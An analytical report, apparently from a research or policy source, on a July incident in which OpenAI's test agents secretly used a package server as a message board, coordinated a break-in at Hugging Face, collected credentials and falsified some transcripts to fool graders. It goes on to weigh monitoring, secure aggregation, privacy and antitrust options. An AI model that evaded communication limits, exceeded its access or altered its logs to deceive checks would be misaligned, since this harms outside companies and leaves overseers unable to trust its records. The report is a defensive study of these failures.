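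On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company had yet connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this reply as the moment when OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the account at Organization 1.

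Hugging Face could see what the agents had done, but OpenAI had the information showing whose agents they were. A few matching identifiers were enough to connect the two companies' information, but only after someone compared them. The public had to wait until 26 August for OpenAI's full report. In late July, outsiders had a 23-page account from Hugging Face and a seven-point update from OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

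### Missing times and falsified entries

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run, but not for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues searched for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

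The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together. Estimates for stretches with few known times may be off by hours, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours. The method is accurate enough for most hourly counts. But if one agent replies to another within five seconds, a 12-second error can reverse the order of the two actions. The estimates are also too imprecise to measure a recovery time of a few seconds.

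The transcripts were also incomplete. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search for any agent that had used the message board brought the total to about 1,300. To check this larger set, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the package server and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained.

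Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. They had found ways to make a transcript show a false result, or a different command from the one that ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to deceive the software that they believed would grade their transcripts, and the investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive people.

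All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The 7% figure is probably too low, because the search missed at least one case they already knew about, and skilful falsification might leave no trace. OpenAI's technical report says that no observed attempt had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the logs and transcripts were separate records.

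Zhao's proposal to compare an agent's log with an independent record would help here, and tracing the 100 messages was one such comparison. But agents must not be able to alter the independent record. By 13 July, agents had administrator access to the package server, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered many of the messages, but could not rule it out.

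### Which counts would have stood out

In hindsight, the most obvious signal was that there were any messages at all, since OpenAI had not allowed these agents to communicate. The package server could have worked like a network telescope, where any traffic is suspicious. In an ordinary agent ecosystem, the presence of messages would not be suspicious, because agents exchange them all day for legitimate reasons.

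Message volume also grew quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about 400 an hour. This was already close to the average up to the end of 13 July, which was a little over 500 an hour. In the next three hours the rate fell to about 255 an hour, and only 23 more agents began posting. A fixed threshold would have worked better here than the method Zou and colleagues developed for worms, which tests for steady exponential growth and might have classified this pattern as a passing burst.

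The number of new participants per hour is harder to interpret, since it rose on 10 and 11 July partly because OpenAI launched more agents. A changing base rate can similarly inflate estimates of how many events trigger others. Dividing the number of new participants by the number of agents running would remove much of the effect of the launches.

Counting entries on the server instead of messages would have produced a different error. The server limited the length of each entry, so agents split their files into pieces. These pieces made up about 1.05 million of the 1.2 million entries on the message board, with an average of 179 per file. If agents had sent the files independently, with all of a file's pieces arriving in one counting window, the variance-to-mean ratio would have been about 179. The earlier formula would then have given n = 0.93, where n is the number of further events that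 each event triggers. An analyst would have concluded that the agents were close to runaway growth, although none of them was reacting to another.

A still simpler count, of all entries in the part of the server that held the message board, might have worked. There were about 20 million, and fewer than 5% of those outside the board looked like ordinary use. Most of the rest came from agents trying to cheat on their tests. The total was therefore about 20 times what ordinary use would have produced, though this estimate comes from a small sample that an AI model selected. OpenAI would also have needed a clean baseline to notice the excess. Agents had been writing files to the server since April, so a baseline from June would already have included some of the activity.

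Reading a random sample of transcripts could also have revealed the board. If OpenAI was running 30,000 agents, the 1,200 participants made up 4% of them, and a sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one participant. After the first three hours, when only 53 agents had posted, the chance would have been about 16%. A better sample would have concentrated on tasks no model had solved, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

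Nobody has counted how often any of these measures would have raised an alarm during normal testing. Starting tens of thousands of agents at once also causes bursts of legitimate traffic, so a threshold that looks obvious now might have set off too many false alarms.

Message counts were also a poor measure of the harm under way. Activity peaked on 11 July and dropped after about 01:30 the next morning, when many agents stopped at once for unknown reasons. The remaining agents still went on to collect more credentials and copy some of Hugging Face's private source code.

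### Contagion and coordination

Critical slowing down may not appear before an incident like this, because it requires a usual state that the system returns to. The new board had existed for little more than two days before the break-in, and its population kept growing, so it had no such state.

The attack also began with a sudden discovery early on 11 July, when one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the result and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. This resembles the vegetation model in which one flipped patch converts the whole landscape.

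About 54 hours passed between the start of the main board and the first successful attack, which left little time to establish a trend. A single value of the indicator, calculated from a window of 50 hourly counts, would have taken nearly all of that time. Counting every minute would have produced more data, but the population would have been no more stable.

The outage of 4 July may be an exception, because overload can build up gradually. If the package server took longer and longer to clear bursts of requests in the preceding days, its queue might have shown slowing down. Testing this would require the server's load records from those days. Even a correct warning would have revealed only that the server was overloaded, not that agents were cooperating.

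For the attack itself, the spread of behaviour would have been a more direct measure. An observer could have tracked the share of the board's readers that later took part in a joint project. This requires a record of what agents read as well as what they wrote, because an agent can change its behaviour without posting. Counting messages between pairs of agents would also miss much of the influence, since many agents read messages that were not addressed to them.

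Coordination was also visible in the assignments agents sent each other. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. A sharp rise in the number of agents taking instructions from a single source could be a warning, although legitimate teams of agents have coordinators too.

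### What other vantage points would reveal

In the July incident, one company ran the agents, supplied their models and hosted the server they used to communicate. Agent ecosystems with several operators rarely have one company that can observe all of this. The table compares what companies in more common positions can see. Except for what the incident established, its contents are inferred from what each kind of company normally handles.

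| Vantage point | What it can see | What it misses | In the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | What its models read and write, including their reasoning | Agents on other companies' models | OpenAI could have seen nearly everything |
| Cloud host | Running programs and network traffic | The purpose of the activity | Modal hosted an application that agents used as a relay |
| Tool registry | Which tools exist and who downloads them | How agents use a tool afterwards | The package server was an exception, because it carried the messages |
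| Platform | Every action on its own service | The agents' owners and their activity elsewhere | Hugging Face saw the attack on itself |
| Payment network | Payer, payee, amount and time | Anything that involves no payment | Probably nothing, since the agents used credentials they had found |

How much a model provider sees depends on its share of the agents. If its models run a share s of them and agents exchange messages at random, it can read a message whenever either the sender or the recipient uses its models. That is a share of

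1 − (1 − s)²

A provider with a share s of the agents sees the reasoning on both sides of only s² of the messages. With 30% of the agents, it could read 51% of the messages but see the reasoning on both sides of only 9%.

A shared message board is much easier to observe because a single participant can read everything on it, so a provider with a small share of the agents could discover the whole conversation. But agents can switch channels. Before the main board existed, they had used a different part of the package server, and some exchanged files through outside services. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages.

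### Watching a market of agents in real time

A live monitor for a market with many companies' agents would have to combine several of these vantage points. For example, each platform and model provider could report every minute how many messages agents sent and how many agents contacted someone new. These counts are cheap to collect. Understanding the messages costs much more. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI computing in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, and the AI agents that did most of the reading still made mistakes.

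Message counts alone cannot distinguish a busy day from an attack. The investigators needed the messages' content to estimate that about 60% of those on the afternoon of 11 July concerned Hugging Face. But storing content creates a privacy risk. Agents had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems on the board, so a monitor that archived every message would have held those credentials. A monitor could reduce this risk by collecting only counts until an alarm is raised, then letting named investigators read the relevant messages for a limited time.

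A company that ran the monitor could trade on other agents' orders, and if it could also stop agents, it could stop a competitor's. This is a reason to give the task to an organization that runs no agents. That organization would still depend on the companies that hold the records. OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and those dates left out the week when agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings.

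### From an alarm to a halt

OpenAI already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run this software on the July tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI refined its monitoring knowing what the agents had done, and it gives no false alarm rate.

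A day would have been enough for people to respond, since OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July about five and a half hours after the alert. By the lead-time calculation used for the Slammer worm, an equally fast response to the first messages on the main board would have left about two days to spare. Unlike with Slammer, people had time to act on what they had seen but did not.

OpenAI has since set time limits for responding to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its software flags suspicious activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to its technical report, OpenAI is also developing tools to halt tests across the company, and a system that would end a test if the alerted staff do not respond quickly.

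These limits still leave agents time to coordinate. At the rate of the first three hours, they would post about 400 messages during the two 30-minute periods. A halt stops only OpenAI's models. It would not stop another company's agents that had read the same messages, or remove programs the agents had already left running on someone else's servers.

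## Pooling records between competing companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the July attack, and they connected it only by comparing what they knew. Some forms of instability are even harder to find because they don't appear in any single company's records.

Suppose 20 operators each count their agents' orders every minute, and each count has a variance of 1. At first the counts are independent. Then the agents start to follow the same signals, and the correlation between any two operators rises to 0.2. No operator's own variance changes. But the total for m operators with correlation ρ has a variance of

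m + m(m − 1)ρ

For 20 operators, this rises from 20 to 96. The table shows the figures for smaller groups. The last column uses the earlier formula for telling two variances apart by three standard errors.

| Operators in the total | Variance before and after | Measurements needed on each side of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 2 and 2.4 | about 1,080 |
| 5 | 5 and 9 | about 104 |
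| 10 | 10 and 28 | about 34 |
| 20 | 20 and 96 | about 15 |

At one count a minute, 20 operators would need 15 minutes of data after the change, and two operators would need 18 hours.

The total also fluctuates more if every operator becomes more erratic. To separate the two causes, the operators can also pool the sum of their individual variances. If each variance doubles without any correlation, the variance of the total and the sum of the variances both reach 40. If only the correlation rises, the variance of the total reaches 96 while the sum stays at 20.

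### Adding numbers without revealing them

The simplest way to pool records is to send them all to one organization, as brokers do for the stock market's audit trail. But competing companies may not trust anyone with that much information. They can instead use secure aggregation to compute a total without showing their own figures to anybody.

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a basic version. Suppose companies A, B and C have counted 5, 8 and 3 orders. They add and subtract as if on a dial numbered 0 to 99, where 0 follows 99, so 104 becomes 4 and −6 becomes 94.

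1. Each company privately sends a different random number from 0 to 99 to each of the others.
2. Each company takes its own count, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts those it sent and publishes the result.
3. Anyone can add up the published results.

| Company | Count | Received | Sent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 + 95 | 41 + 77 | 94 |
| B | 8 | 41 + 33 | 12 + 60 | 10 |
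| C | 3 | 77 + 60 | 95 + 33 | 12 |

The published results add up to 116, or 16 on the dial, which is the correct total. Every random number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. A's published 94 reveals nothing by itself, because every other result was equally likely.

If A and B share their counts with each other, they can still subtract them from the total of 16 and learn C's, so a group needs more than a few members. The basic version also works only if every member finishes. If C's system fails after the first step, the results from A and B add up to 4 on the dial instead of 13. An overload that took one operator offline could therefore disable the monitor when it was most needed.

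Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the method on property loans at three American banks, using public quarterly figures from 1986 to 2010. This shows that the arithmetic works, but not that the total would have warned of anything. They also suggest that a live index of hedging in S&P 500 futures could have warned of the 2010 flash crash, but they did not test this. The dispute over VPIN is a reason to doubt that one more index would have been enough.

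### Tests on network traffic

*SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2010) presents software that lets separately run computer networks combine traffic counts and security alerts. Each network hides a number as the starting point of a random curve and gives each of several servers one other point on that curve. With nine servers, any five can reconstruct the number, but four hold no information about it. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its two points. The servers then reconstruct only the total, even if some of them have failed.

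The researchers tested SEPIA with 5 to 25 networks and up to nine servers, processing data in five-minute windows.

| Task | Computing time per window | Networks it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 21 traffic totals | Under 1.6 seconds | No estimate |
| Adding separate counts for 65,535 network ports | Under 1.5 minutes | About 140 |
| Measuring how evenly traffic is spread over the ports | Under 1.5 minutes | About 110 |
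| Counting the distinct networks that traffic came from | Under 1.5 minutes | About 75 |
| Finding alerts that many networks have in common | Under 3.5 minutes | About 30 to 100 |

The last column is an extrapolation. No test included more than 25 networks.

These times could be fast enough even for agents that react within a fraction of a second, because the operators would not need a new calculation for every measurement. Each could count events every tenth of a second and submit 600 counts together once a minute, a much smaller batch than 65,535 port counts. The operators would keep the fine sampling interval and lose only a minute or two of lead time, provided their clocks agreed to well within a tenth of a second.

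Burkhart and colleagues also applied SEPIA to recorded traffic from August 2007, when a Windows update restarted huge numbers of computers and the internet telephone service Skype failed for two days. The traffic came from 17 customers of a Swiss academic network. For each customer and for the total, a detector learned the normal level from four days of data, then flagged any time window more than three standard deviations from it.

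On average, 65.6% of the abnormal windows were visible only in the total, 20.3% in both the total and the customer's own data, and 14.1% only in the customer's data. Six customers would have learned of the Skype problem 1.2 to 23.4 hours before it appeared in their own data.

The total alerted these customers to a failure that had already begun elsewhere, which is different from showing that a system is losing stability. It may also exaggerate what pooling adds, because two customers hosted busy Skype relay computers and had far larger disturbances than the rest. In some time windows, the disturbance may have been obvious to those two but invisible to most customers. Another customer had banned Skype and would have received a false alarm. Burkhart and colleagues suggest publishing the number of affected networks along with the total, which would help with both problems.

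### Services in use

Secure aggregation now runs on a large scale, though mostly for a different purpose. Divvi Up, a service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, collects statistics from software such as the Firefox browser. Each browser splits its measurement into two shares and sends each share to a server run by a different organization. The organizations can read a measurement only if they combine their shares.

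*Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) describes a multi-party computation service that has processed 4.5 billion reports in more than three years. The paper estimates that one of the service's two servers would have cloud costs of about $2,000 a month at 100 million reports a week. Twenty operators each sending one count a second would produce about 12 million reports a week, so computing costs are unlikely to prevent pooling.

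Even so, Geoghegan and Jones say practical deployments remain rare. Divvi Up uses the *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, which was still a draft standard in October 2026. The people contributing data are browser users, who do not compete with each other.

Thirteen financial institutions, including rivals, trained a shared fraud detector in a trial by Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. They sent the model to each institution's data instead of moving the data. The shared model found twice as many known frauds as a model trained at one institution. But the trial's ten million transactions were artificial, and Swift does not report a false alarm rate. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase.

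Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is developing a secure computing service that many statistical projects can share. Talviste (2025), in *JOCONDE MPCaaS*, explains that some data holders do not accept a single central collector, and that starting from scratch for every pilot is wasteful. Agent operators could also save effort by using an existing service.

### Differential privacy and its cost

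A total can reveal a company's figure even if nobody sees the individual figures. If 19 operators publish a total every minute and a twentieth joins, the sudden increase is roughly the newcomer's count. Differential privacy adds random noise to published results to limit what anyone can infer from them.

The standard definition compares two situations that differ only in one operator's data. No published result may be more than exp(ε) times as likely in one situation as in the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a variance of

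2(Δ/ε)²

where Δ is the most that one operator can change the total. Suppose the 20 operators cap their counts at 2.5 standard deviations above or below the usual level. Then Δ is 5, and an ε of 1 requires noise with a variance of 50. Someone who sees the total can then revise the odds between any two possible counts by a factor of at most 2.7.

With the noise added, the variance rises from 70 to 146 instead of from 20 to 96. It now only doubles, and the occasional large values in Laplace noise make the variance harder to estimate. The operators would need roughly 100 measurements on each side of the change instead of 15.

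The noise can also produce what looks like critical slowing down. A true autocorrelation of 0.61 is measured as 0.17 when noise makes up most of the variance, and as 0.40 once the agents start to move together. An analyst could mistake this rise for slower recovery, although the recovery time has not changed. Because the operators know the variance of the noise, they can correct both indicators, but they cannot get back the lost precision.

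Publishing totals repeatedly is a bigger problem for a monitor. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε add up, so 100 totals with an ε of 1 each have an overall ε of 100, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. To keep the overall ε at 1, each total would need noise with a variance of 500,000. More refined rules require much less noise, but the amount still grows with the number of totals.

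Protecting individual agents takes much less noise than protecting whole companies. If one agent can change the total by at most 0.05, noise with a variance of 50 is enough to protect it over all 100 totals, even by the simplest rule. Operators who worry mainly about their customers' privacy could choose this weaker protection, but it would not hide a company's overall activity from its rivals.

### False reports and missing operators

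A method that hides each company's figures also hides false reports. Suppose the 20 operators' figures vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and one operator exaggerates its fluctuations ninefold. Its variance becomes 81, and the variance of the total rises from 20 to 100, which looks just like the agents starting to move together.

Limiting each report to a fixed range prevents most of this. In Divvi Up, contributors attach a cryptographic proof that their data is valid. The servers can check the proof without seeing the data, but a false count within the range would still pass. If no count can be more than 2.5 standard deviations from its usual level, one operator's variance cannot exceed 6.25, and that operator can raise the total's variance only to about 25.

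Abbe and colleagues would keep inspections and penalties, but they argue that companies have little reason to lie when nobody can see their figures. A trading firm may still misreport to prevent an alarm that would halt its agents, however well the system protects its secrets. An auditor could compare some of the firm's reports with its trading partners' records, since both sides should count each transaction.

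Some operators may not take part, and those with the most to hide may be the most likely to decline. If ten of the 20 join and the correlation rises among all 20, the variance of the participants' total still grows from 10 to 28. But if the correlation rises only among the ten that stayed out, that variance stays at 10, and the rise can't be detected from the total.

Abbe and colleagues expect companies to join voluntarily because the cost is low. They cite Markit, a consortium in which dealers pooled confidential prices for credit default swaps, which insure against defaults. Markit's members got prices they could use every day, whereas a stability monitor would benefit its members only in rare emergencies. If the warnings were public, companies could also benefit without contributing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that sharing bodies could charge fees and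 make some benefits depend on reporting incidents.

A published alarm could also set off the crash it was meant to prevent if thousands of agents read it and sold at once. Abbe and colleagues hope that companies would instead become more cautious as they saw the danger grow.

### What competition law allows

Competitors who exchange information can use it to keep prices high. American Action Forum, a policy institute, cites a recent settlement between the US Department of Justice and Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors. The department alleged that Agri Stats' reports helped the processors raise prices and cut production.

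US law has no fixed list of data that agent operators can safely share. The table roughly estimates the risk of sharing each kind, based on how useful it would be to companies trying to coordinate.

| Data | How rivals could use it | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Current or planned prices and bids | To agree on prices and notice who undercuts them | Leave it out |
| Planned releases and spare capacity | To avoid competing for the same customers | Leave it out |
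| Orders or spending per minute | To estimate demand and each other's sales | Pool it, but publish only the indicator |
| Messages, errors and retries per minute | Limited, unless one company dominates the total | Publish totals for many companies |

In 1993, US agencies wrote "safety zones" for health care, which were conditions under which they would normally not challenge an exchange of prices or costs. Other industries also relied on them. Broadly, a third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic needed at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25% of it, and could not let readers identify any company's figures. The agencies have since withdrawn the policy.

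Secure aggregation fits most of these conditions. Twenty operators of equal size would each contribute 5%, and no third party would need to see their figures. The exception is the delay, because three-month-old data can't warn of a collapse that takes minutes. The operators could immediately publish only the indicator or an alarm, and release the totals months later for research.

Aggregation still leaves some risks. Members of a price-fixing agreement could watch a live total of orders to find out whether someone was breaking it. Darius and colleagues include tacit price-fixing by agents in their list of 17 risks, and agents could learn to use such a feed without anyone telling them to.

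### The legal position in late 2026

Companies currently have little official guidance. CEI, a free-market research group, notes that the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. CEI asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the update, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for more certainty about sharing information through privacy-enhancing technologies. An article in Lawfare argues that the uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating on safety.

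The public dispute is about a much bolder kind of cooperation than pooling records. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration rejected the request as "moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to pass such an exemption through Congress.

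In September, chatbot subscribers sued four of the companies. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes their claim that the companies harmed paying customers by coordinating to slow AI development. The suit alleges that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an agreement. That allegation may make lawyers more cautious about private data exchanges too.

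For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another warned that courts may not be allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

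These answers concern an agreement to slow down, so they apply only indirectly to pooled message counts, which don't restrict anyone's business. A shared monitor would be closer to such an agreement if its members promised to halt their agents together after every alarm. Members could reduce the antitrust risk by deciding separately how to respond, though this would shorten their lead time. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

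The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects a narrower form of sharing. It lets companies exchange information about cyber threats with the government and with each other (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). It also includes protection from antitrust claims and other liability (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026).

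The act is in force only until 11 December 2026. It lapsed on 30 January, and four days later Congress revived it until the end of September. A stopgap measure then extended it to December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech to any long renewal.

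Even if Congress renews the act, it would probably cover only part of the data a monitor needs. Details of an attack by agents look like threat information, but minute-by-minute counts of ordinary orders do not, and an indicator needs those counts to establish what is normal.

### Sharing bodies, incident reports and a public observatory

The Frontier Model Forum is the main voluntary body for developers of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and in 2025 its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can quickly alert a competitor to a specific danger, but the companies share individual findings, not regular measurements. *AI Security Priorities* lists privacy-preserving ways to share incidents as work still to be done, and calls for lasting systems in place of general promises to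 cooperate.

Several governments make developers report serious incidents, and Fischer and Presta (2026) compare the rules in *AI Goes Off Script*. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

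The reporting thresholds are high, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident of agents breaking out has clearly met the American ones. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, which considered the information insufficient, but it remains unclear whether the law required a report.

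Reporting rules may also miss the operators that matter most in an agent ecosystem. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that New York's law selects developers by the cost and computing power of training their models, so it takes little account of how much freedom an agent has or which tools it can use. When people run openly available models on their own computers, the developer cannot observe incidents. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying an agent.

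A public observatory would work more like RouteViews, with operators regularly supplying data that anyone can use. The data might come from a scheme proposed in *Internet 3.0* (2025), in which agents in a marketplace publish only summary statistics of their interactions so that others can find the most competent ones. Agents that want customers would have a reason to take part, but also a reason to make their figures look better. The scheme is designed for ranking agents, so a stability monitor would need counts at much shorter intervals.

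| Arrangement | What others receive | Continuous series? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Individual findings, when members choose to share them | No |
| Sharing under the 2015 cybersecurity act | Signs of particular threats, sometimes within minutes | Of threats only |
| California | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases | No, only accounts after the event |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | A report within 72 hours | No, only accounts after the event |
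| EU | A report without undue delay | No, only accounts after the event |
| Public observatory | Regular statistics, open to everyone | Yes, if operators supply them often enough |

Companies could begin contributing to a continuous series voluntarily, like the North American grid companies that share sensor readings. But agents' records are more sensitive, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details even from aggregated data.

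Incident reporting could still help if its rules changed. GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses and incidents during training and testing, make it easier to trace agents to their operators, and preserve specified data. Preservation rules are needed because records can be lost, as happened in July when OpenAI's rebuild of its package server erased the agents' messages. If the specified data included every operator's counts at fixed intervals, investigators could pool them after an incident and check whether the total had changed beforehand. They could also run this check on ordinary weeks to count false alarms, without waiting for competitors to agree to share live data.
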